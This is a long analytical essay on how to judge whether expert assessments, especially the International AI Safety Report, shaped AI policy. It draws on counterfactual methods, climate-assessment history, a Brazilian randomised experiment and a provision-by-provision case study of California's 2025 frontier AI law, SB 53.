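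Hindsight makes it harder to judge what would have happened without the assessment. According to Levy, people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand, so a law that passed will look as if it was bound to pass. Forecasts, lobbyists' briefings and news reports from before the decision can help correct for this. The evaluator can also ask a sceptic to make the strongest case for the opposite account, then check both accounts against the same documents.

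### Four ways the outcome could have differed

Fearon observes that explaining why an event happened means explaining why it happened rather than something else, so the evaluator should name the alternatives. Without an assessment, there might have been no policy, a later policy, a different policy, or the same policy with weaker support. The table applies these alternatives to the claim that the Report contributed to the founding of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

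| Answer | What would have happened without the Report | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | The General Assembly never founds a panel | Diplomats who opposed a panel in 2023 and changed their minds because the Report showed that one could work |
| A later policy | It founds the same panel in 2026 or 2027 | Negotiators who put off a decision until they had seen the interim report |
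| A different policy | It founds a panel that makes recommendations, or one with a different kind of membership | Drafts of the terms of reference that changed after someone compared them with the Report's rules |
| The same policy with weaker support | It founds the same panel, but more governments object or fewer contribute money | Governments that gave the Report as a reason for their support |

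It is also possible that nothing at all would have been different.

The claim that there would have been no panel without the Report is the hardest to defend. The UN advisory body that proposed the panel already existed when the UK commissioned the Report, and anyone could have copied the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. Mahoney and Barrenechea, in *The logic of counterfactual analysis in case-study explanation*, consider claims that an outcome would not have happened without a particular cause among the most useful for case studies. Such claims are useful partly because they are easy to attack, since a critic needs only one convincing alternative route to the same outcome.

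It is easier to imagine that the panel would have been designed differently without the Report. Negotiators who had followed the Report's progress might have deliberately left out a second panel of government nominees, like the one that comments on the Report's drafts. But they might equally have been reacting to the IPCC, where governments negotiate the summaries.

If an assessment brings a duty to test models into force a year early, officials will have test results for an extra year's worth of models. This benefit is easy to undervalue because the law ends up the same. If the law would have had weaker support without the assessment, that may make no difference for years, until a new government looks for policies to cut.

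### When officials would have heard the same facts anyway

Facts about AI risk reach governments by many routes. Companies publish test results, national institutes test models, journalists investigate, and the breaches of 2026 gave some officials direct experience of what AI agents can do. If several causes were each enough to produce a policy, the policy was *overdetermined*, and it would still have been adopted without any one of them, even the one officials relied on.

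In an invented example, a finding that safety tests often miss dangerous capabilities can reach a drafting team in time through any of four independent routes. The chance is 60% through the Report, 50% through a national institute, 50% through journalists and 40% through company disclosures. The team misses the finding only if all four routes fail.

| Version of history | Chance that the team learns of the finding | Loss from removing the Report |
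|---|---|---|
| The Report exists | 94% | |
| No Report, and the other routes are unchanged | 85% | 9 points |
| No Report, and journalists who relied on it now have only a 30% chance | 79% | 15 points |
| No Report, and the institute publishes its own review, which raises its chance to 70% | 91% | 3 points |

The result depends on what the other sources would have done without the Report. If they had stayed the same, about 64% of the teams that learned of the finding would have got it from the Report, though often from another source as well. All of these teams could truthfully tell an interviewer that the Report had informed them. But only about 10% of the teams that learned of the finding would have missed it if the Report had not existed.

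In this example, removing any one source makes fairly little difference, but removing all four would leave every team uninformed. A government deciding whether to fund the next edition should consider what it would lose if only the Report were removed. If it is deciding whether it needs outside evidence on AI at all, it should consider the loss of every source.

The other sources may not fully replace the Report. A company has little reason to publicise the weaknesses of its own tests, and an accident shows that something can happen but not how often. An official could have known every fact in the Report without knowing which of them most experts accept. To check whether the ministry already had a finding, the evaluator can collect everything it received before the Report, and mark which documents contained the finding and how firmly they stated it. If two documents stated it as firmly as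 the Report did, the Report probably added little except its authority.

Clark and colleagues suggest, based on only one or two of their environmental cases, that an assessment's influence depends on how much other information it competes with. Officials who work on AI have a great deal of other information.

Sometimes nobody can list the routes. *Effectively empowering* (Maas, Montana and colleagues, 2021) describes a long-term study of Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. The Commission's influence ranged from the rapid adoption of recommendations to a diffuse "atmospheric" effect that was impossible to separate from the effects of other sources. When influence is that diffuse, an evaluator can't say what would have happened without the assessment.

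### What happened with environmental assessments

The history of climate policy lets an evaluator compare one scientific assessment with earlier ones that had less effect. In October 1985, scientists from many countries met at Villach, Austria, and stressed that governments needed to act on climate change. By the end of 1988, governments had set up the IPCC, and a conference in Toronto had called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics* (2024) notes that Villach is known as a pivotal moment in the rise of climate change as a political issue. Earlier assessments, from the 1970s onwards, had failed to have this effect.

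Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, compared the assessments and found no significant change in their scientific conclusions. This casts doubt on the common explanation that the Villach scientists reached a new consensus and considered all the important greenhouse gases instead of carbon dioxide alone. The Villach group did emphasise different facts, was unusually international, and saw a better chance that governments would act. Several of its members then promoted the findings. Meanwhile, governments negotiated an agreement to protect the ozone layer, and the United States had an exceptionally hot summer in 1988.

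Franz adds that some developments may have shaped both the conclusions at Villach and governments' interest in the climate. If so, they are confounders, and Villach's effect was smaller than its reputation suggests. By the late 1980s, the debate about how to respond had little in common with the scientists' conclusions.

The comparison with earlier assessments shows that a scientific review was not enough by itself to make governments act, but not whether they would have acted without one. To test that, we would need a case in which the politics were as favourable as in the late 1980s but no new assessment appeared. The ozone agreement and the heat might have been enough to prompt action. But Franz found that people who already wanted action used Villach to reinforce their case, so without it their case would probably have been somewhat weaker.

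Clark and colleagues' book also compares countries that had the same assessments. Frank Biermann's chapter looks at India, where global climate and biodiversity assessments mattered far less than in richer countries. *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?*, a study of the same subject, finds that their effect there was limited, though not zero. Global environmental problems ranked low on the national agenda, India had little independent capacity to study them, and few experts from developing countries took part in the assessments.

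Similar differences between countries could mislead an evaluator of the Report, because a country with its own testing institute and AI experts is better placed both to use the Report and to regulate AI without it.

In Central and Eastern Europe, assessments of acid rain became more influential over time. Stacy VanDeveer attributes most of the increase to changes in the wider political context and little to changes in the assessments. An evaluator who looked only at the later years could easily have credited better reports for the increase. But political context doesn't explain everything. Liliana Andonova compared how Poland and Bulgaria responded to assessments commissioned by the EU and the World Bank, and traced the differences to how the assessments were carried out, from collecting data to writing the final reports.

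These cases are more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. Clark and colleagues chose them to develop ideas about influence for later researchers to test, and a different selection might have made politics look less important.

### Comparing countries before and after the Report

Researchers could compare AI policy in countries that were exposed to the Report with policy in countries that were not, before and after it came out. They would have to record the same policy, such as a duty to test models, in the same way in every country and at several dates. They would also have to measure each country's exposure. Nomination of an adviser is easy to observe, but attendance at briefings would be a better measure.

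The invented figures below show the share of countries with such a duty.

| Group | Two years before the Report | When it came out | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 countries that nominated an adviser | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| 100 countries that did not | 4% | 5% | 10% |

After the Report, the share rose by 20 percentage points among the nominating countries and by 5 points among the others, a difference of 15 points. But the nominating countries were already moving faster. In the two years before the Report, their share rose by 10 points and the others' by 1, a difference of 9 points. If that difference had continued without the Report, only 6 of the 15 points could be the Report's effect. Six points is about two countries out of 30, and a single election could account for the change in either one.

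The comparison is fair only if, without exposure to the Report, the nominating countries would have changed in the same way as the others. Fearon shows that any causal reading of such data depends on an assumption like this. That assumption is hard to believe here because exposure was far from random. The UK offered places on the advisory panel to countries it had invited to a summit on AI safety.

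The Report is also free to read, so the other 100 countries may have used it too, which would make its effect look smaller than it was. And every country got each edition on the same day, so other events that month could have produced the same pattern.

Accidents can provide a fairer comparison. Levy describes a study by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken of whether individual leaders affect wars and political institutions. They compared successful assassination attempts with failed ones. Countries where someone tries to kill the leader differ from other countries, but whether the attempt succeeds depends largely on luck. An evaluator of the Report could look for ministries that had arranged a briefing but missed it because of a cancelled flight, though there may not be many. The Report's secretariat could create more of these chance differences by offering briefings in a random order.

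### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

Hjort and colleagues did something similar in Brazil. In late 2016, 1,818 mayors of small and medium-sized municipalities were due to attend a convention for mayors about to start a new term. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on increasing tax revenue, and did not invite the other 937.

The session covered studies of a simple measure, sending taxpayers a letter reminding them to pay. A local instructor showed the mayors an example, told them how much such letters had increased payment elsewhere, and gave them a short written summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they used reminders. They reached someone in 81% of the municipalities.

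About 32% of the municipalities in the uninvited group were using reminders. Attending the session raised the figure by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3.

Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, and they were younger and better educated than those who stayed away. Comparing these two groups would have mixed the effect of the session with the effects of those differences, so Hjort and colleagues compared everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't. The invitation raised adoption by only about 4 points, and they scaled up this difference to allow for the invited mayors who never came.

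These figures allow an evaluator to estimate how much of the adoption was due to the session:

**attributable share = (adoption with information − adoption without it) ÷ adoption with information**

Without the session, 31.7% of municipalities adopted reminders. The session added 10.3 percentage points, bringing adoption to 42.0%. Dividing 10.3 by 42.0 gives about 25%, so among the municipalities whose mayors attended and which later used reminders, roughly one in four did so because of the session, and the rest would have used them anyway.

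The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- *The mayors who attended would otherwise have behaved like the uninvited group.* The 31.7% is an average for all uninvited municipalities, including those whose mayors would have ignored an invitation. If the attenders' own figure without the session would have been 45%, the share falls to 19%. If it would have been 25%, the share rises to 29%.
- *The session put nobody off.* If it persuaded some mayors not to send letters, it must have persuaded more of the others than the formula suggests.
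- *The invitation worked only through attendance, and the uninvited mayors learned nothing from it.* Hjort and colleagues later emailed the summary to invited mayors who had missed the session, though few opened the link.
- *Officials answered truthfully.* Tax staff, who had little reason to please the researchers, gave similar answers to the mayors.

The sample is also too small to estimate the attributable share precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about zero to 21 percentage points, so the share could be anywhere from zero to about 40%. Because the researchers measured adoption only once, some of the municipalities in the 25% may simply have started sooner than they otherwise would have.

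The formula applies to a group, so it can't identify which municipalities the session changed. The counterfactual was a convention without the session, so the experiment estimates the effect of the whole session, not of the research findings alone. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters existed, and that a plain recommendation might have worked as well.

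### Why reminder letters are a poor guide to AI regulation

Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously political, and because several randomised trials had shown they work. They warn that mayors might respond less readily to evidence for a costlier or more controversial policy. AI regulation is both costlier and more controversial, and the rich companies that bear its costs can lobby against it. A minister convinced by the evidence still has to persuade her cabinet and parliament, whereas a mayor can usually just order the letters. The evidence for any particular AI rule is also much weaker, because no government has tested an AI law in a randomised trial.

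Governments often don't adopt even cheap measures. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed up 73 randomised trials in which 30 American cities had tested changes to how they communicate with residents. The cities adopted the tested changes in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did little to predict which ones. The strongest predictor was whether the city had tested a new version of something it already sent out, because staff could then keep the new wording. By analogy, a finding in the Report may be more likely to change a test that a national institute already runs than to create a new legal duty.

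The Report's attributable share depends on how common a policy would have been anyway, as well as on the size of the effect, so it need not be below 25%. If 2% of countries would have required tests without the Report and 4% do so with it, the effect is only two points but the attributable share is 50%. If 60% would have required them anyway and the Report raises this to 65%, the effect is five points but the share is only about 8%. To use the formula for AI policy, an evaluator would need an estimate of how many governments would have acted without the Report, and the Brazilian experiment can't provide one.

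## A full example: California's expert report and its 2025 frontier AI law

California's 2025 law on frontier AI is a good case for combining these methods because the bill's early versions, the expert report behind it and the legislature's analyses are all public. Many people credit the report with the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a law firm's briefing, says the law adopts "key elements" of the experts' work. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) says the law "builds on recommendations" from the experts. Both descriptions could be accurate even if the law would have turned out the same without the experts' work.

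### From veto to signature

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety protocols, hire independent auditors and be able to shut their models down. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state board to oversee the rules.

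Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that "Safety protocols must be adopted", but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wanted rules that rested on empirical evidence and could adapt as the technology changed. The same day, he announced that he had enlisted leading experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

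Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. They published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments on it and released the final version in June as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report sets out principles for policy but doesn't argue for or against any bill.

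Wiener's new bill, SB 53, changed several times over the same months. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the dates of the bill's later versions, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) gives the date of the last vote.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 as a statement of intent |
| 27 February | He turns it into a bill on whistleblowers and public computing |
| 18 March | The experts publish their draft |
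| 17 June | The experts publish their final report |
| 8 July | SB 53 now includes published safety protocols and incident reporting |
| 17 July | Assembly amendments add independent audits and a revenue threshold |
| 5 September | The last amended version has no audits and a higher revenue threshold |
| 13 September | The Senate gives its final approval, by 29 votes to 8 |
| 29 September | Newsom signs the bill |

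The January text shows that Wiener planned to use the report before he could have read it. He intended to propose safeguards that might include the group's findings, according to the deleted wording printed in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The group published its first draft ten weeks later.

### The claim, provision by provision

The claim to test is that the draft or final report caused Wiener or the Assembly's committees to put particular provisions into SB 53 that they would otherwise have left out. The claim fails for any provision that was in the bill before 18 March, unless the experts had advised Wiener privately. It is also harder to defend for any provision that was in SB 1047, because Wiener could have reused it from his own earlier bill.

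| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 in February 2025 | California report | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Yes, with redactions | No | Yes, as a principle | Yes, for the largest developers |
| Incident reporting | Yes, by developers | No | Yes, required of developers and optional for users | Yes, required of developers and optional for the public |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but for fewer people |
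| Thresholds | 10^26 computing operations and a training cost above $100 million | Computing cost of at least $100 million | Computing power only as a first filter, with a way to change the measure | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties, with an annual review |
| Public computing cluster | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audits | Yes | No | Yes, as outside evaluation | No |

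The public computing cluster, CalCompute, was in SB 1047 and in the February version of SB 53, both of which predate the expert report, so the idea did not come from the report. Bommasani and colleagues mention public funding for computing only when they summarise comments on subjects outside their scope.

The whistleblower protection also came too early to be credited to the report. The California report suggests protecting employees who report dangerous conduct even when it breaks no law. The February version of the bill already did this by protecting anyone who reported a "critical risk", and it came out 19 days before the experts published their draft.

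Published frameworks and incident reporting both pass the test. The bill had neither in February, nor on 8 April, when senators discussed a version limited to computing and whistleblowers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). It had both by 8 July, three weeks after the final report.

But SB 1047 had also contained both. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, summarises SB 1047 at length but omits that bill's requirement to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. An evaluator who relied on that summary would wrongly conclude that incident reporting was a new idea in 2025.

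### Wording that came from the report

The bill's text shows that its drafters worked closely from the California report. By July, SB 53 opened with a list of findings. In one, the drafters praised the working group for recommending "sound principles", and in six others they repeated sentences from the report almost word for word.

The report calls "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" key instruments for increasing transparency. The bill's version of that sentence, one of the six, leaves out third-party evaluations. SB 53 didn't require any at the time, so the drafters seem to have edited the quotation to fit their bill.

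Two passages in the 8 July version of the bill are much better evidence that the report changed the bill. The first concerns outside evaluators who test a model before release. Bommasani and colleagues wanted the public to know how much time and access these evaluators get, whether they are independent, and whether the developer restricts what they can disclose. The bill required developers to publish the same three things, in the same order.

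The second passage concerns how the state should update its definition of a large developer. The report recommends considering three features of any threshold: how early a developer can know that it applies, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. The July bill directed the Attorney General to consider when developers could know whether the rules covered them, how complex that was to determine, and whether others could check. The drafters could have found each idea elsewhere, but they probably didn't choose both sets of three by chance.

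The design of incident reporting also suggests that the report influenced SB 53, though less clearly. SB 1047 required reports from developers. The California report recommends combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and SB 53 combines compulsory developer reports with voluntary ones from any member of the public. The federal cybersecurity agency already accepts both kinds, as Bommasani and colleagues note, so the drafters had at least one other example to follow.

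Lawmakers later weakened the two provisions that most closely matched the report. By September, the bill required large developers to summarise only the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It also no longer let the Attorney General change the definition of a large developer, and instead had the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature each year. Someone who compared the report only with the final law would miss the best evidence that the report influenced the bill.

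### Credit the report didn't earn

Officials and campaigners also credited the report with provisions that it can't have caused. The July committee analysis quotes the report's advice to focus on risks that go beyond those of earlier technologies. It then says that "to that end" the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. But the bill's February version already used the same figures to define a "critical risk", with nearly the same list of dangers.

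The bill's sponsors, three advocacy groups, made a similar mistake. In their letter, reprinted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), they match parts of the bill to four recommendations in the report. One of the four is on whistleblowers, but the dates show that the bill already contained the main idea.

In July the committee's staff pointed to the report's warning that computing power is a poor measure when used alone, and the bill's author agreed to add a second test, annual revenue above $100 million. Staff took that figure from Anthropic, an AI company that had proposed its own transparency rules on 7 July. The experts had advised against general company-level thresholds, partly because some influential AI developers are small by ordinary business measures, though they accepted that a revenue threshold might suit a law meant to spare start-ups. The report may therefore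 have prompted the committee to look for a second threshold, but Anthropic's proposal better explains why it chose revenue above $100 million.

Some of the credit given to the report is also out of date. In the Senate's analysis of 12 September, Wiener states that the bill lets the Attorney General adjust its scope, as the report recommended, but lawmakers had removed that power at least a week earlier. His statement is nearly identical to the one in the July analysis, so an evaluator should count the two as one piece of evidence.

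### Other explanations

Four other explanations, and one the evaluator might easily overlook, could account for some or all of the law.

*Reuse of SB 1047* explains most of the law's subjects and its threshold of 10^26 operations, which is the same in both bills. It doesn't explain why Wiener left frameworks and incident reporting out in February and put them back by July. He may have been waiting for the report, or he may have planned to add them later whatever the experts wrote.

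*Companies' existing commitments* explain why lawmakers asked for frameworks in particular. One of the bill's findings states that developers had already promised to create safety protocols and publish the results of risk assessments. The sponsors described the new duties as minimal compared with what companies were doing voluntarily. But the main commitments dated from 2024, so they can't explain the timing. The July committee added a duty to publish the capability levels at which a developer takes extra precautions. Its staff justified this with passages from Google and OpenAI documents that they had found in the California report, so the report passed on an existing company practice.

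*European rules* are a weaker rival explanation for the law. The committee named the EU's AI Act, along with SB 1047 and the California report, as an inspiration for the bill's flexible scope. But California requires developers to publish their disclosures about reducing risk, while the AI Act, according to Bommasani and colleagues, directs them to authorities and to firms that build on the models. California's computing threshold is also ten times higher than Europe's.

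*New York's RAISE Act* is easy to overlook because it was still only a bill when the committee met in July, though the legislature had recently passed it. It also required safety protocols and incident reports, and it defined the incidents in a similar way. The California report can't be the source of the detailed definitions because it doesn't contain any, as several commenters on the draft complained.

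Bargaining over what the governor would sign is the best explanation for the September changes to the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in a second *SB 53 (Wiener)* analysis for 11 September, lists ways lawmakers narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. When Newsom signed the law, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation".

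The audits are a useful test because the California report's experts and the opposition wanted different things. The experts had argued that transparency isn't enough without outside assessment, and in July the committee cited them at length when it added annual audits from 2030. Lawmakers had removed the audits by 5 September. The final law also has no legal protection for independent researchers who test models, another measure the experts favoured. The report's support wasn't enough to get recommendations into the final law when they met serious resistance.

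### Weighing the evidence

In the table, "strongly" means the evidence is at least ten times as likely under the explanation it favours as under its main rival. "Moderately" means about three times as likely, and "slightly" means less than twice as likely. These likelihood ratios are rough judgements.

| Evidence | Explanation it favours | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| The bill gained frameworks and incident reporting after the final report | The report, over the older company commitments and European rules | Moderately |
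| SB 1047 already had both | Reuse of SB 1047 | Moderately |
| New York passed a similar bill in June | Copying from New York | Slightly |
| The July bill has the report's three details about outside evaluators | The report | Strongly, for those details |
| The July bill has the report's three tests for a threshold | The report | Strongly, for the review of thresholds |
| Members of the public can report incidents | The report, over SB 1047 | Moderately |
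| The findings repeat the report's sentences | Drafters who had read it, but for either real use or political cover | Strongly for reading, hardly at all for the reason |
| The drafters cut "third-party evaluations" from one of those sentences | Political cover | Moderately |
| The revenue figure matches Anthropic's proposal | Companies' own proposals | Strongly |
| Lawmakers added the audits and then dropped them | Bargaining | Strongly |
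| The governor, the senator and the experts praised the report | None | Hardly at all |

The praise is weak evidence because everyone who gave it had a reason to do so whether or not the report had changed anything. Newsom had commissioned the report, the experts had written it, and Wiener needed Newsom's signature on the bill. The experts' own statement was fairly modest. They said that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

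### A verdict on each provision

The second column of the table shows judgments about contribution, and the third shows judgments about attribution. "Very likely" means about 90%, "likely" about 75%, "unlikely" about 25% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

| Provision | The report contributed | The bill would have lacked it otherwise | Main kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Likely | Unlikely | Symbolic, to support the policy |
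| Details about outside evaluators, in the July version | Very likely | Likely | Instrumental |
| Developers' duty to report incidents | Likely | Unlikely | Symbolic, to support the policy |
| Public's option to report incidents | Likely | About even | Instrumental |
| Whistleblower protection | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Symbolic, to support the policy |
| Computing threshold | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | None |
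| Revenue threshold | About even | Unlikely | Symbolic, to support the policy |
| Review of the thresholds | Very likely | About even | Instrumental |
| Public computing cluster | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Symbolic at most |

The first row covers published frameworks, which are the centre of the law. The report probably helped to bring them back into the bill. But Wiener had already proposed them once, companies had accepted the idea and New York's legislature had passed something similar, so they would probably have returned in 2025 or soon afterwards even without the report. The July wording on reviewing thresholds came very largely from the report, but SB 1047 would also have let a state body update the rules, and Newsom had called for adaptability in his veto message.

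There is little sign of conceptual use. The most likely example is the move from SB 1047, which would have banned dangerous releases, to a law that mainly requires disclosure. Wiener had already dropped the ban by February, before the draft report appeared, and the veto of SB 1047 is enough to explain why. The move therefore doesn't show that the experts taught lawmakers to gather evidence first.

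### Whether the report was political cover

Newsom vetoed one AI safety bill and a year later signed another by the same senator. A report by experts he had chosen gave him a respectable reason to sign the second bill, even if he learned nothing about AI from it.

The thresholds make this more plausible. In his veto message, Newsom complained that SB 1047 focused on the most expensive, large-scale models and could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed, has much the same focus. It uses the same computing-power threshold, and only developers with more than $500 million in revenue have to publish frameworks. If he had vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it focused on large models, he should have objected to SB 53 too. The bills differ more in what they demand of companies, since SB 53 has no state board, no audits and no power to block a release.

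Alternatively, the experts may have persuaded Newsom that computing power was an acceptable place to start. They described it as an imperfect measure that might work as a first filter, which is close to how the law uses it. The public record doesn't show whether they persuaded him or gave him political cover.

Political cover can still matter a great deal. If Newsom would have vetoed the same text without the report, the report was necessary for the whole law, including the provisions it didn't suggest. The report likely made signing easier. It is much less certain that he would have vetoed the bill without it, because by September the bill was already far weaker than SB 1047 and had Anthropic's support.

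### How the International AI Safety Report reached the bill

The California report drew heavily on the Report's first full edition, published seven weeks before the California draft. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that they "build directly upon" it for their account of what AI can do and what risks it poses. Bengio also reviewed their draft. They mostly use the Report's interim title, so searching only for the newer name would miss most of their references to it.

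One passage can be followed all the way into SB 53:

1. Bommasani and colleagues summarise the Report as finding "unclear but growing evidence" for some risks. They list large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control.
2. Wiener's statement in the July analysis quotes the words about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and credits them to the California working group.
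3. The bill's findings refer to "growing evidence" of catastrophic risks, and name hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

The Report very likely contributed to this finding, although the findings name only the working group. The drafters made the wording more confident by dropping "unclear", and they left out the effects on jobs, which the bill doesn't address. Both omissions suited the bill, but the drafters had some basis for dropping "unclear", because the California report also says that evidence about weapons and loss of control had grown since March.

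The Report also reached the Assembly directly. The committee's July analysis opens with the Report's account of the evidence dilemma and cites the Report by page number on cyberattacks and loss of control. Staff also described Newsom's veto message as stressing "the evidence dilemma", a phrase Newsom hadn't used. He wrote the message four months before the Report's first full edition came out. The staff had applied the Report's framing to an older document, which is a small but fairly clear case of conceptual use.

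It is harder to show that the Report affected any of the law's duties. Bommasani and colleagues say they explored transparency and incident reporting because of gaps in the evidence, so the Report could plausibly have influenced those provisions. But some of them had already recommended incident reporting in a federal AI committee's advice that they helped write, and they would probably have recommended it again without the Report. Since the California report was only one of several causes, the Report is unlikely to have been necessary for any duty in the law.

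### Records that would change the verdict

The most useful missing records are Wiener's working drafts from January to July 2025. If a draft from before 18 March already required developers to publish frameworks, the report probably didn't contribute to that requirement. If the first draft with the requirement came with a note citing the experts, attributing it to the report would be easier to defend. Emails between the working group and Wiener's office from before 27 February could still support the claim about whistleblowers if they showed that he had private advice or an early copy of the text.

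Messages between the offices of Wiener and Newsom would help show whether the report served as political cover. An offer from Newsom's office in late 2024 to sign a bill limited to transparency would suggest that he had made up his mind before the experts wrote anything. A request in September 2025 to keep a provision because the experts had recommended it would suggest that their report influenced the law.

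Interviewers should start with the people who drafted the July version and ask which documents they were using. They should also speak to the committee's staff, the sponsors, the governor's legislative advisers and a lobbyist who opposed the bill. Asking each of them why the audits were dropped would be a good way to find out how much the report influenced private discussions.

### Why California is an easy case

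Influence should be easier to find in this case than in almost any other. The governor, whose signature the law needed, commissioned the report and chose the people who led it. They wrote about the problem that had led him to veto the previous bill, and they offered policy principles, which a drafter can copy into a bill. A senator had already introduced a bill and was waiting for their findings. The legislature also published enough versions of the bill for outsiders to see what changed.

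The International AI Safety Report has few of these advantages. It makes no recommendations, and it serves some 30 governments with different laws and timetables. California's report had all of the advantages, and it probably shaped several details of the law and made it easier to sign, but most of the main provisions had other likely sources. A claim that the International AI Safety Report alone produced a major law elsewhere would therefore need better evidence than official praise and similarities between the report and the law, since the California case has plenty of both.
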